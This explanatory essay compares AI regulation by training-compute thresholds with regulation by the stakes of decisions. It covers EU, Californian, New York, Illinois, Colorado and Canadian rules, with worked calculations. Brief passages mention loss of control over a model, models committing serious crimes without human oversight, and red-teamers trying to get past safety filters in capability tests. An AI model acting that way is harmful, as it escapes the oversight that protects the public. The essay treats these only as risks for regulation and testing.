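# Regulating AI by Model Capability or by the Stakes of Decisions

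## Two places to draw the line

Lawmakers have set the scope of their rules on artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. A model-level threshold attaches duties to an AI model because of a property of the model itself, most often the amount of computation used to train it. A decision-level threshold attaches duties to a use of AI because of what is at stake for the people it affects, whatever model is used. The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds, as does the law of some American states, where they are spread over several statutes.

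Suppose a bank uses a small program to decide on loans. The program calculates a score from an applicant's income, debts and payment history, and the bank refuses everyone below a cut-off. A competent analyst could build it on an office laptop. Meanwhile, an advertising agency uses one of the largest AI models in the world to draft slogans for a shoe shop. A rule based on computation would apply to the agency's model but not to the loan program, which is far too small. A rule based on stakes would apply to the loan program instead of the slogan writing, because a refusal can lead to a family losing its house.

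There are arguments for both results. The model that drafts slogans can also do many other things, some of them dangerous, and those other uses are the case for a rule based on computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, notes that systems able to write working code also help people create malware. It adds that several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. The case for regulating the loan program is that its only task is an important one.

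In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their cost and size, without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. He also complained that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. That complaint is not quite fair, because by his own description the duties fell on the companies that train large models and those that supply the computing power. An agency using a large model to write slogans would have had no new duties. His point that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous is harder to answer.

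### What a threshold does

Thresholds are common in every field of regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote after the veto, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity gets closer scrutiny. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets count as systemically important and get extra attention from the Federal Reserve. Online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU face stricter rules than smaller ones. Thresholds appeal to regulators because a small staff cannot study every bank or every model, but can use a number to quickly sort most of them into those that have duties and those that do not.

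The drawback is that the number is usually a proxy, an easily measured quantity that represents one that is hard to measure. Some proxies are very closely tied to the harm. American law, for example, limits lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million, and lead itself poisons children. A bank's assets are a less direct proxy for the damage its failure would do. Training compute is less direct still, since a model's size does not determine who will use it or for what. The California report adds that most risks rise gradually while a threshold is a sharp cutoff, so two nearly identical cases can fall on opposite sides of it.

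Every threshold therefore produces two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a case that falls above the line, and so is subject to the rule's duties, although it poses little risk of the harm the rule was meant to prevent. A false negative is a case that falls below the line although it poses a considerable risk of that harm. Whether something is a mistake depends on the purpose of the rule. If lawmakers wrote a compute threshold to prevent mass casualties, it is not a mistake that the threshold leaves out the loan program. The program becomes a false negative only when somebody presents the compute threshold as the whole of AI regulation. Likewise, a rule based on stakes does not cover a powerful model that nobody has yet put to a listed use, but that is a gap only if the rule was supposed to deal with what such models might do.

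Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, expect a low compute threshold to catch many harmless models and a high one to miss some risky ones. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares the computation needed for various harmful campaigns using small AI models with that needed for ordinary business and academic work with audio, video and text. It finds that a limit tight enough to block the attacks would also disrupt much of the ordinary work.

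In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Michelle Lopes Maldonado calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. Under-inclusion leaves the harm unregulated and may also give people a false sense of security, which was one of Newsom's worries about SB 1047.

A better proxy would reduce both mistakes, but better proxies tend to become available later. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but test results require a model to test, and effects on the public appear only after people use it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes the same trade-off between training compute, which regulators can measure reliably but which may be a poor proxy, and statistics on actual use, which can reflect risk well but are hard to collect. Researchers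 disagree about what to do. Some defend compute thresholds if lawmakers design them carefully, some reject them outright, and others would accept them only alongside measures closer to the harm.

### Models, computation and the people responsible

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its full rated speed. At that rate, a thousand chips would take about a year to reach the AI Act's threshold for models, 10²⁵ FLOP, and ten thousand would take the same time to reach California's, 10²⁶. Real training runs fall short of the rated speed,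 so they would need more chips to finish in that time. Fitting a simple scoring formula to 100,000 past loans takes perhaps 10¹⁰ operations, which one such chip could in principle perform in less than a thousandth of a second, so no compute threshold that lawmakers could plausibly set would cover the bank's program.

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The bank's program, by contrast, is a narrow tool. Regulators also distinguish a model from a system, which is the finished product built around it. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that adds a chat window, web access and content filters. Model-level thresholds apply to models, while decision-level thresholds apply mostly to uses of systems.

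After the first large training run, developers can fine-tune a model by training it further on additional data, to adapt it to a task or make it more useful in general. According to Heim and Koessler, this usually takes around 1% of the original computation. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student gains part of the teacher's ability. Inference compute is the computation a model uses each time it answers or acts after training. Developers made much of their recent progress by letting models compute for longer before they answer. Yet *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares the existing compute thresholds, finds that all of them count computation during training and none attaches a duty to computation at inference.

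Under the AI Act, a provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in the course of its work. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* gives the example of a company that develops a tool for screening CVs (the provider) and a bank that uses the tool on its job applicants (the deployer). One firm can be both, such as a bank that builds its own loan program and uses it.

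### Scale of consequence

To compare the two lines it helps to have a measure of what they are supposed to track. The scale of consequence of an action is how severe its possible effects are, how many people they reach and how far anyone can undo them. The three parts come from human rights practice. The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Severe human rights impact* lists the gravity of a harm, the number of people it affects or could affect, and how easily those people could return to their earlier position. It takes only one of the three to make an impact severe, so a grave harm to a single person qualifies. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a non-binding method for assessing AI systems, works with the same parts and includes how long the effects last. (Both documents use "scale" for the gravity of the harm alone, a narrower sense than the one here.)

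By this measure, a loan refusal is serious for the applicant and partly reversible. Another lender may approve the loan, but that won't return a house the family has already lost. Each refusal affects one household, but a bank that runs every application through the same faulty program repeats the mistake thousands of times. Under the Council of Europe's method, assessors should add up such effects. A bad slogan reaches many people, does little harm to any of them, and soon disappears. If someone used the same large model to help make a biological weapon, the possible harm would be extreme, widespread and mostly irreversible.

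The likelihood of a harm is a separate factor from its scale. The AI Act defines risk, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Keeping the two apart matters because very different harms can have the same expected number of victims. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of an accident that injures ten thousand people and the certainty of injuring one person each have an expected total of one victim, but if the accident happened, hospitals would have ten thousand people to treat instead of one.

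Much of the disagreement over thresholds comes from people focusing on different parts of this measure. Maldonado points out that American laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, define catastrophic risk as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. These harms are severe and far-reaching, but most have a low or unknown probability. Decision-level rules deal with individually smaller but much more frequent harms in hiring, lending or public benefits. The AI Act's concept of systemic risk is broader than the American concept of catastrophic risk. It covers large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, including harm to fundamental rights as well as to public health and safety.

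### Different duties for different people

The two kinds of threshold also apply to different people. A model-level threshold places duties mainly on developers. Under the AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists these separately from the lighter duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, such as technical documentation and a public summary of the training material.

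A decision-level threshold places duties on the organisation that uses the system. For uses that the AI Act classes as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. If such a decision harms someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision, according to *Deployer obligations* by the Austrian regulator RTR. The duties on model providers have applied since August 2025, but the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk uses in fields such as recruitment until December 2027.

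Dividing the work this way is practical because developers and the organisations that use their models know and control different things. A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before release and change it if the results are bad. But it doesn't know whose loan applications the model will help assess, and if it publishes the model for download, it may never learn how people use it. A bank knows the applicant and can reverse the decision, but it could hardly test a large model for its usefulness to weapon makers. Even Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, want bias and discrimination in hiring, education and public services dealt with where organisations apply the models, and they think most AI rules should not depend on training compute.

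The division holds up as a summary, although providers of high-risk systems must also assess them against the Act's requirements. In *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, Tristan Marcelin writes that the Act regulates AI systems "according to the risks they pose" and general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". The word "capabilities" is generous, because the Act initially infers them from training compute.

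That inference can fail, and a list of sensitive uses can miss the decisions that do the most damage. Companies also adapt to the lines that lawmakers draw. A developer may find a way to build a capable model with less training compute, and a deployer may describe a decision as something else or have an employee sign off on whatever the program recommends. Each kind of threshold can therefore be judged by how closely it follows the scale of the consequences and how hard it is to avoid.

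## How a model-level threshold works

A developer usually knows before training whether a model will exceed a compute threshold. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for months, so the company has to decide the model's size and the amount of training data in advance. Under the AI Act, the developer uses those plans to estimate the training compute and notifies the European Commission if the model will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can then accept the extra duties or argue that the model should be exempt. American state laws rely on the same kind of estimate, but their threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and they provide no procedure for seeking an exemption.

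### Estimating the compute

For an ordinary large language model, the estimate takes one multiplication:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model processes during training. If the developer trains on the same text twice, its tokens count twice. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Multiplying a value by the parameter and adding the result to a sum takes two operations, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes roughly four more.

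Suppose a company plans a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Training this model would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ but below the threshold of 10²⁶ in the American state laws. The company would have to notify the Commission, but the state laws would not apply to this model. With the same data, the model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach 10²⁶.

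The formula applies to "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time, and developers then usually count only the active ones. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also offer a method that works for any design. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach. For Nvidia's H100 chip, the guidelines use a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second and assume that training reaches half of it. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about 84 days to train the model in the example.

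Either way, the developer has to know which computation to count. Under the AI Act, the total includes all computation meant to improve the model before its release, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. If an older model writes a hundred practice problems and the developer keeps the best ten, the computation behind all hundred counts, unless the data is public. Testing the finished model does not count, and neither do failed experiments that only taught the staff something. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a trillion tokens of non-public text from another 400-billion-parameter model would add 8 × 10²³ FLOP to the example, or roughly 2%. The American laws count the original run together with later fine-tuning and other material modifications, but their definitions do not mention artificial data, so the same model could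 have slightly different totals under European and American rules.

The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. This margin makes no difference in the example, because even the lowest plausible figure is far above 10²⁵ and the highest is far below 10²⁶. It matters near a threshold, where a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ might be using 1.04 × 10²⁵. For this reason, the guidelines tell developers who start below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute use and to notify the Commission if the expected total rises above it.

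### Notification and rebuttal in the EU

Compute matters under these rules only if the model is general-purpose. As a rough test, the Commission looks for more than 10²³ FLOP of training compute and the ability to produce language, or to produce images or video from text. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech passes the test but is still not general-purpose, because it can do only one thing. Systems that only play chess or predict the weather are outside the rules too. American lawmakers similarly limited their laws to "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks.

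The AI Act imposes heavier duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The main condition for this category is that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Measuring this directly would mean comparing every new model with the best existing ones, so Article 51 uses training compute as a proxy. If a model's training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that it has high-impact capabilities unless the provider shows otherwise.

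The definition is relative, and the Commission expects the bar to rise as models improve. A model may therefore be among the most advanced one year and well behind the next, even though it is no less able to do harm. The compute threshold, by contrast, stays the same until someone changes it. As ordinary models increasingly pass 10²⁵, more providers will be able to argue reasonably that theirs are not at the frontier, and officials will have more of these arguments to review. Article 51 lets the Commission adjust the threshold or add other tests through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that does not require reopening the whole law. The Center for Data Innovation still gave the EU figure as 10²⁵ in August 2026.

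A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Providers plan their compute in advance, so the notice may be due before training begins. It must give the compute estimate to two significant figures and explain the method, so the company in the example would report 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and show the multiplication.

Under Article 52, the company can attach arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. It might submit scores on standard tests, or forecasts of those scores if the model does not exist yet, and details of the model's design and data. The Commission then decides whether this evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question, giving more weight to the compute figure the further the model exceeds the threshold. For a model at 3.6 times the threshold, the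 company would need fairly convincing scores.

A provider cannot escape the classification by pointing to its safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider has to keep assessing and reducing. This seems right, since someone who stole the model could remove the filters, and a company exempted because of its filters would no longer have a duty to maintain them.

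The extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, even while officials consider a provider's objection. If officials accept the objection, the duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision, but it must notify them again if the facts change substantially. If they intend to reject it, they show the provider a draft of the decision and let it respond. The guidelines do not bind companies, and the EU's Court of Justice is the final authority on what the Act means.

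### Designation below the line

The Commission can also classify a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. It may act on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include the model's size, its training data and compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, its test results, and its reach. The Commission presumes a large impact on the market when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model, and it also considers the number of registered individual users.

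The user counts come closer than any other part of the model-level rules to measuring how many people a failure could affect. They are still a crude guide to consequences, because ten thousand firms might use a model to write slogans or to give medical advice.

A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission can also designate a model and fine its provider if the provider fails to notify it that the model has crossed the compute threshold. The duties then apply from the date the model crossed the threshold.

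Designation brings the same duties as crossing the compute threshold, and they apply for as long as the model exists. According to the European Commission, the evaluations must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Companies must report incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, and secure the buildings and machines as well as the model. A company that releases its model free under an open-source licence is exempt from some of the paperwork for general-purpose models, unless the model has systemic risk.

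Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. The Center for Data Innovation notes that this code focuses on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The assessments may therefore be narrower in practice than the Act's definition of systemic risk, which also mentions fundamental rights. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, but models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

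### The 10²⁶ line in American law

The American figure comes from an executive order on AI that President Biden signed in 2023, which required developers of models above the threshold to report on them to the government. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a note from the law firm McDermott, traces the Illinois threshold to that order. According to the Center for Data Innovation, no model on the market had crossed the threshold at the time. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, became the first to cross it in February 2025. President Trump had revoked the order a month earlier, but the threshold remained in state law.

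California acted first when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law has applied since January 2026. Its text, reproduced in the AI law archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties.

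All frontier developers must publish a short report when they release a new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. The larger companies must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about them. They must summarise their risk assessments with each new model. Normally every three months, they must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, including models that the public cannot use.

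Once a model counts as a foundation model, SB 53's coverage depends only on whether its training compute exceeds 10²⁶ operations. A company whose model is just above the threshold cannot avoid coverage by showing that the model is mediocre, and the state cannot designate an unusually dangerous model just below it. This makes the law easier to apply than the EU's, but a badly placed threshold stays in force until the legislature changes it. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend updates, starting by 1 January 2027. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists the criteria for that review, which favour compute over test results. They include whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, how simple the definition is and whether outsiders can check it.

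New York eventually adopted the same definition. Its RAISE Act originally combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a requirement that the computation cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amended act on 27 March 2026, and it closely follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). One difference is that New York's Department of Financial Services gets broad power to make rules under the act as well as to enforce it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York could therefore fill in details without passing another law.

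Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that it goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and may have no financial interest in the developer. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework. The audit does not certify that the model is safe, and a company could pass by following a weak framework.

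Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws, which share the same compute and revenue thresholds. Their main differences are these:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
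| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In all three states, developers have only 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

These laws rest on the view that legislators do not yet know enough to prescribe particular safeguards. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies choose their own methods and disclose them, and the government checks their claims. John Bailey similarly argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology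 that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's audit will answer part of that objection starting in 2028.

Congress has not passed an equivalent. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft, uses the same 10²⁶ definition, according to the Center for Data Innovation, but as a draft it imposes no duties. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects members of the new Congress to want stricter rules but notes that the administration prefers light ones and could veto any bill. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating what Latham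 & Watkins describe as a voluntary government review of new frontier models.

### Thresholds based on dangerous capabilities

Companies also set their own model-level thresholds, based on what a model can do in tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced voluntary safety frameworks with such thresholds in 2023 and 2024. SB 53 has since made frameworks compulsory for large frontier developers in California. Each framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how the developer tests for them, and which safeguards it applies depending on the results.

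The threshold in a company's framework is absolute. It might be whether the model could give a beginner serious help with a biological weapon, and the answer doesn't change when a rival releases something better. The EU's AI Act sets a relative threshold, based on how a model compares with its strongest competitors.

A developer whose framework contains that question might answer it by recruiting sixty people with no laboratory training and asking each to write a plan for growing a harmless microbe that resembles a dangerous one. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the new model, in a version that does not refuse questions, because a determined user might find a way around the refusals. Specialists would mark the plans out of 100 without knowing who had the model. Before the trial, the company would decide to treat the threshold as crossed if the average mark with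 the model was at least double the average without it.

Say the group without the model averages 22 and the group with it averages 55, which is two and a half times as much. The model has crossed the threshold, so under the framework the company must hold back the release until it has added protections, perhaps a filter for dangerous biological questions and tighter security against theft. Outside testers try to get past the filter. Senior staff use the results to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and a summary appears in the public report on the model. If the second group had averaged 30, the company could have released the model with its usual safeguards.

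The numbers are invented, and real results are rarely so clear. Thirty people is a small sample, and someone who can write a plan may still be unable to build a working weapon. A company may also add safeguards before test results are conclusive, as several have done.

The company in this example chose the test, the pass mark and the consequences itself, and SB 53 doesn't prescribe any of them. Once the framework is public, though, a large developer that breaks it can face a penalty of up to $1 million. The developer can still revise the framework, including by raising a threshold it finds inconvenient, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and give its reasons.

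Capability tests do not replace the compute line in American law either, because the line determines who must have a framework. If the model in the imagined trial had used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer had never trained anything larger, California would not have required the test or the filter. In its SB 53 findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

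### Human decisions

None of these duties requires a human to make or check decisions in which a deployed model is used. Under the AI Act, a provider of a model with systemic risk might choose human approval as a safeguard, but the duties attached to the model do not require it. The state laws require documents, reports and, in Illinois, audits.

The phrase "no meaningful human oversight" appears in SB 53 and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, but only in the definition of catastrophic risk. The phrase extends that definition to cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model might commit unsupervised. Developers must consider that possibility when they assess their models, but the definition does not require anyone to supervise the models.

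The duty that comes closest to requiring a decision concerns the model's release. A large developer's framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer makes this single decision about the whole model before customers start making thousands of decisions with it. If the bank replaced its small loan program with a model trained with far more than 10²⁶ FLOP and let it refuse applicants automatically, the model's developer would have all the duties described here and the bank would have none. In the EU, the bank's duty to assign human oversight would come from the rules on high-risk uses, which will also cover the small program once they take effect.

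## How a decision-level threshold works

Under a decision-level rule, the bank has to establish whether the law covers loan refusals, how high the stakes are, and which duties follow. The size of its loan program doesn't matter. Most of these laws also have an influence test, which sets how much the program's output must influence a decision before the duties apply.

Governments identify high-stakes decisions in different ways. The EU, Colorado and California list the kinds of decision that count as high-stakes. Canada's federal government scores each system with a questionnaire. American federal agencies apply a general definition to each use of AI and presume that certain listed uses meet it. A list is the easiest of these methods to apply, but it treats every decision on it alike. Under the AI Act, the bank will have the same duties whether its program handles small overdrafts or mortgages.

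### Lists of decisions

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk under the AI Act. Under the first, a system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that needs an outside safety check before sale, as many medical devices do. The second covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections.

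Annex III covers only specific uses in these areas. Under essential services, it lists software that assesses people's creditworthiness, prices life or health insurance, decides on public benefits or ranks emergency calls by urgency. The list therefore includes the bank's program but not software that detects financial fraud, although a false alarm can leave a customer without access to their own money. Article 6(3) also exempts some systems that do only minor tasks within a listed use. The Act bans nine other practices altogether, which the European Commission says include social scoring and predicting whether individuals will commit crimes.

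The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The duties for Annex III were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which the Council of the EU adopted in June 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a client note from the law firm Shumaker. The duties for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028.

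The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) mentions that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it. The law replaces a broader Colorado act on high-risk AI that never took effect. The new law defines a "consequential decision" as one about someone's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation in seven fields: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services. Offering someone a worse price also counts if it is likely to shut them out in practice. The law excludes nine kinds of activity, including routine scheduling, advertising, content moderation and fraud prevention.

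Exemptions greatly narrow two of the seven fields, health care and insurance. Hospitals, doctors and health insurers covered by the federal medical privacy law are exempt from the main duties, except as employers. They must still give patients a general notice that they use such technology, and a fuller explanation if it determines who gets financial assistance. Insurers already subject to a separate Colorado law on algorithms count as complying in their insurance business. As a result, a patient ranked low for treatment by a hospital's software may have fewer rights under the act than a rental applicant rejected by a landlord's software.

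California's rules under its consumer privacy law also start on 1 January 2027 and use the term "significant decision". *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) finds five fields in common between California's list and Colorado's. California leaves out insurance and public benefits and covers only decisions to provide or deny a service, whereas Colorado also covers some decisions about price.

California also exempts smaller companies. A business is covered only if it has annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing that information. Colorado has no minimum size and includes non-profits. The 100,000 threshold partly reflects how many people a company could affect, but it counts everyone whose data the company holds, including people it never makes a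 significant decision about.

| | EU, Annex III | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Education | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Credit | Yes, except fraud detection | Yes, except fraud prevention | Yes |
| Housing | No entry for private renting or buying | Yes | Yes |
| Insurance | Life and health only | Yes, but many insurers count as complying already | No |
| Health care | Some uses, such as emergency triage | Yes, but most providers are largely exempt | Yes |
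| Public benefits | Yes | Yes | No |
| Police, borders and courts | Yes | No | No |
| Critical infrastructure | Yes | No | No |

A landlord that lets software reject applicants for flats comes under the rules in Colorado and, if it is large enough, in California, but not under Annex III. A police force that uses software to judge the reliability of evidence comes under Annex III, but not under the Colorado or California rules. These differences partly reflect each law's purpose. California's rules belong to a privacy law for businesses, so they leave out government decisions.

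Both American state lists cover only decisions about particular people. A program that controls the chlorine in a town's water makes no such decision, yet a fault in it could injure thousands. Annex III covers the program if it is a safety component of the water supply, but the state lists do not, because they were written with an institution's decisions about an applicant in mind.

### How the EU can extend its list

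The Commission can add uses to Annex III through a delegated act, just as it can change the compute threshold. A new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as great a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already listed. The Commission could perhaps add tenant screening by treating housing as an essential private service. To add a use outside those areas, the EU would have to amend the Act.

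Article 7(2) gives eleven factors for judging the risk. Five of them come closer than anything else in these laws to a legal definition of the scale of consequence:

- how widely people use the system, or are likely to use it;
- how intense the harm could be, and whether it could affect many people or fall disproportionately on one group;
- how far people depend on the outcome, especially if they cannot reasonably opt out;
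- how much power the deployer has over them, or how vulnerable they are for reasons such as age or poverty;
- how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome.

The other six are the system's purpose, the data it uses, its degree of autonomy, any harm it has already caused, its benefits, and the protection existing law provides.

If tenant screening became common in Europe, the Commission would have a fairly good case for adding it. A single refusal would do moderate harm, since the household would lose one flat. But if most landlords in a town used the same program, it could keep a family out of every flat those landlords let. The family could not opt out without giving up the search, and by the time anyone corrected a mistake, other tenants would have moved in.

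When officials assess reversibility, they may not treat an outcome as easily reversible if it harms health, safety or fundamental rights. Those are the harms the Commission is assessing, so the reversibility factor can hardly ever count against adding a use. A wrongly rejected benefit claim that an office corrects the next morning would count as hard to reverse, as would a wrongful deportation. The rule is cautious and prevents companies from arguing that a complaints desk makes a system harmless, but it removes much of the information that a measure of reversibility would normally provide.

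Article 7(2) also gives the factors no weights, so two officials could apply them honestly and disagree. The Commission uses the factors when it changes the list, but companies do not use them to classify their own systems. A firm that uses software to screen three job applicants is therefore in the same class as one that screens 300,000, even though the number of people affected is one of the factors for adding a use to the list.

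### Canada's impact score

Canada's federal government defines the decisions it covers broadly, then measures the stakes of each system. Its rules apply to about 97 federal institutions and cover any system that makes or supports an "administrative decision", one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system is covered even if it only summarises a file for an officer who makes the final decision. The rules exclude systems that apply a fixed legal requirement without judgement, such as a minimum age of 18.

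Before such a system is used, the department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk questions produce the raw impact score. The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, audit trails and privacy, among other things. The department can deduct 15% from the raw score only if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points.

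The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I is up to 25%, Level II is 26% to 50%, Level III is 51% to 75%, and Level IV is 76% or more. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes the levels partly by how long the effects last. Level I decisions often have brief, reversible effects, while Level IV decisions often have irreversible and perpetual ones.

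Suppose the immigration department builds a system that reads applications for work permits and recommends approval or refusal. Its answers might produce these scores:

| Risk area | Maximum | Work permit system |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 55 | 27 |
| Raw impact score | 169 | 90 |

90 ÷ 169 = 53%

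This puts the system in Level III. At Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision, so an officer would have to decide on every permit. At Levels I and II the system may decide without direct human involvement.

Now suppose the department also consults widely, documents its data and improves its privacy protections, and so earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points. That is just over 80%, so the deduction applies:

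90 × 0.85 = 76.5

76.5 ÷ 169 = 45%

The system is now in Level II, so the directive no longer requires an officer to make the final decision. The precautions may well make mistakes less common, but a wrongful refusal would be just as serious for the applicant. Any system with a raw score between 87 and 99 can move to Level II in the same way.

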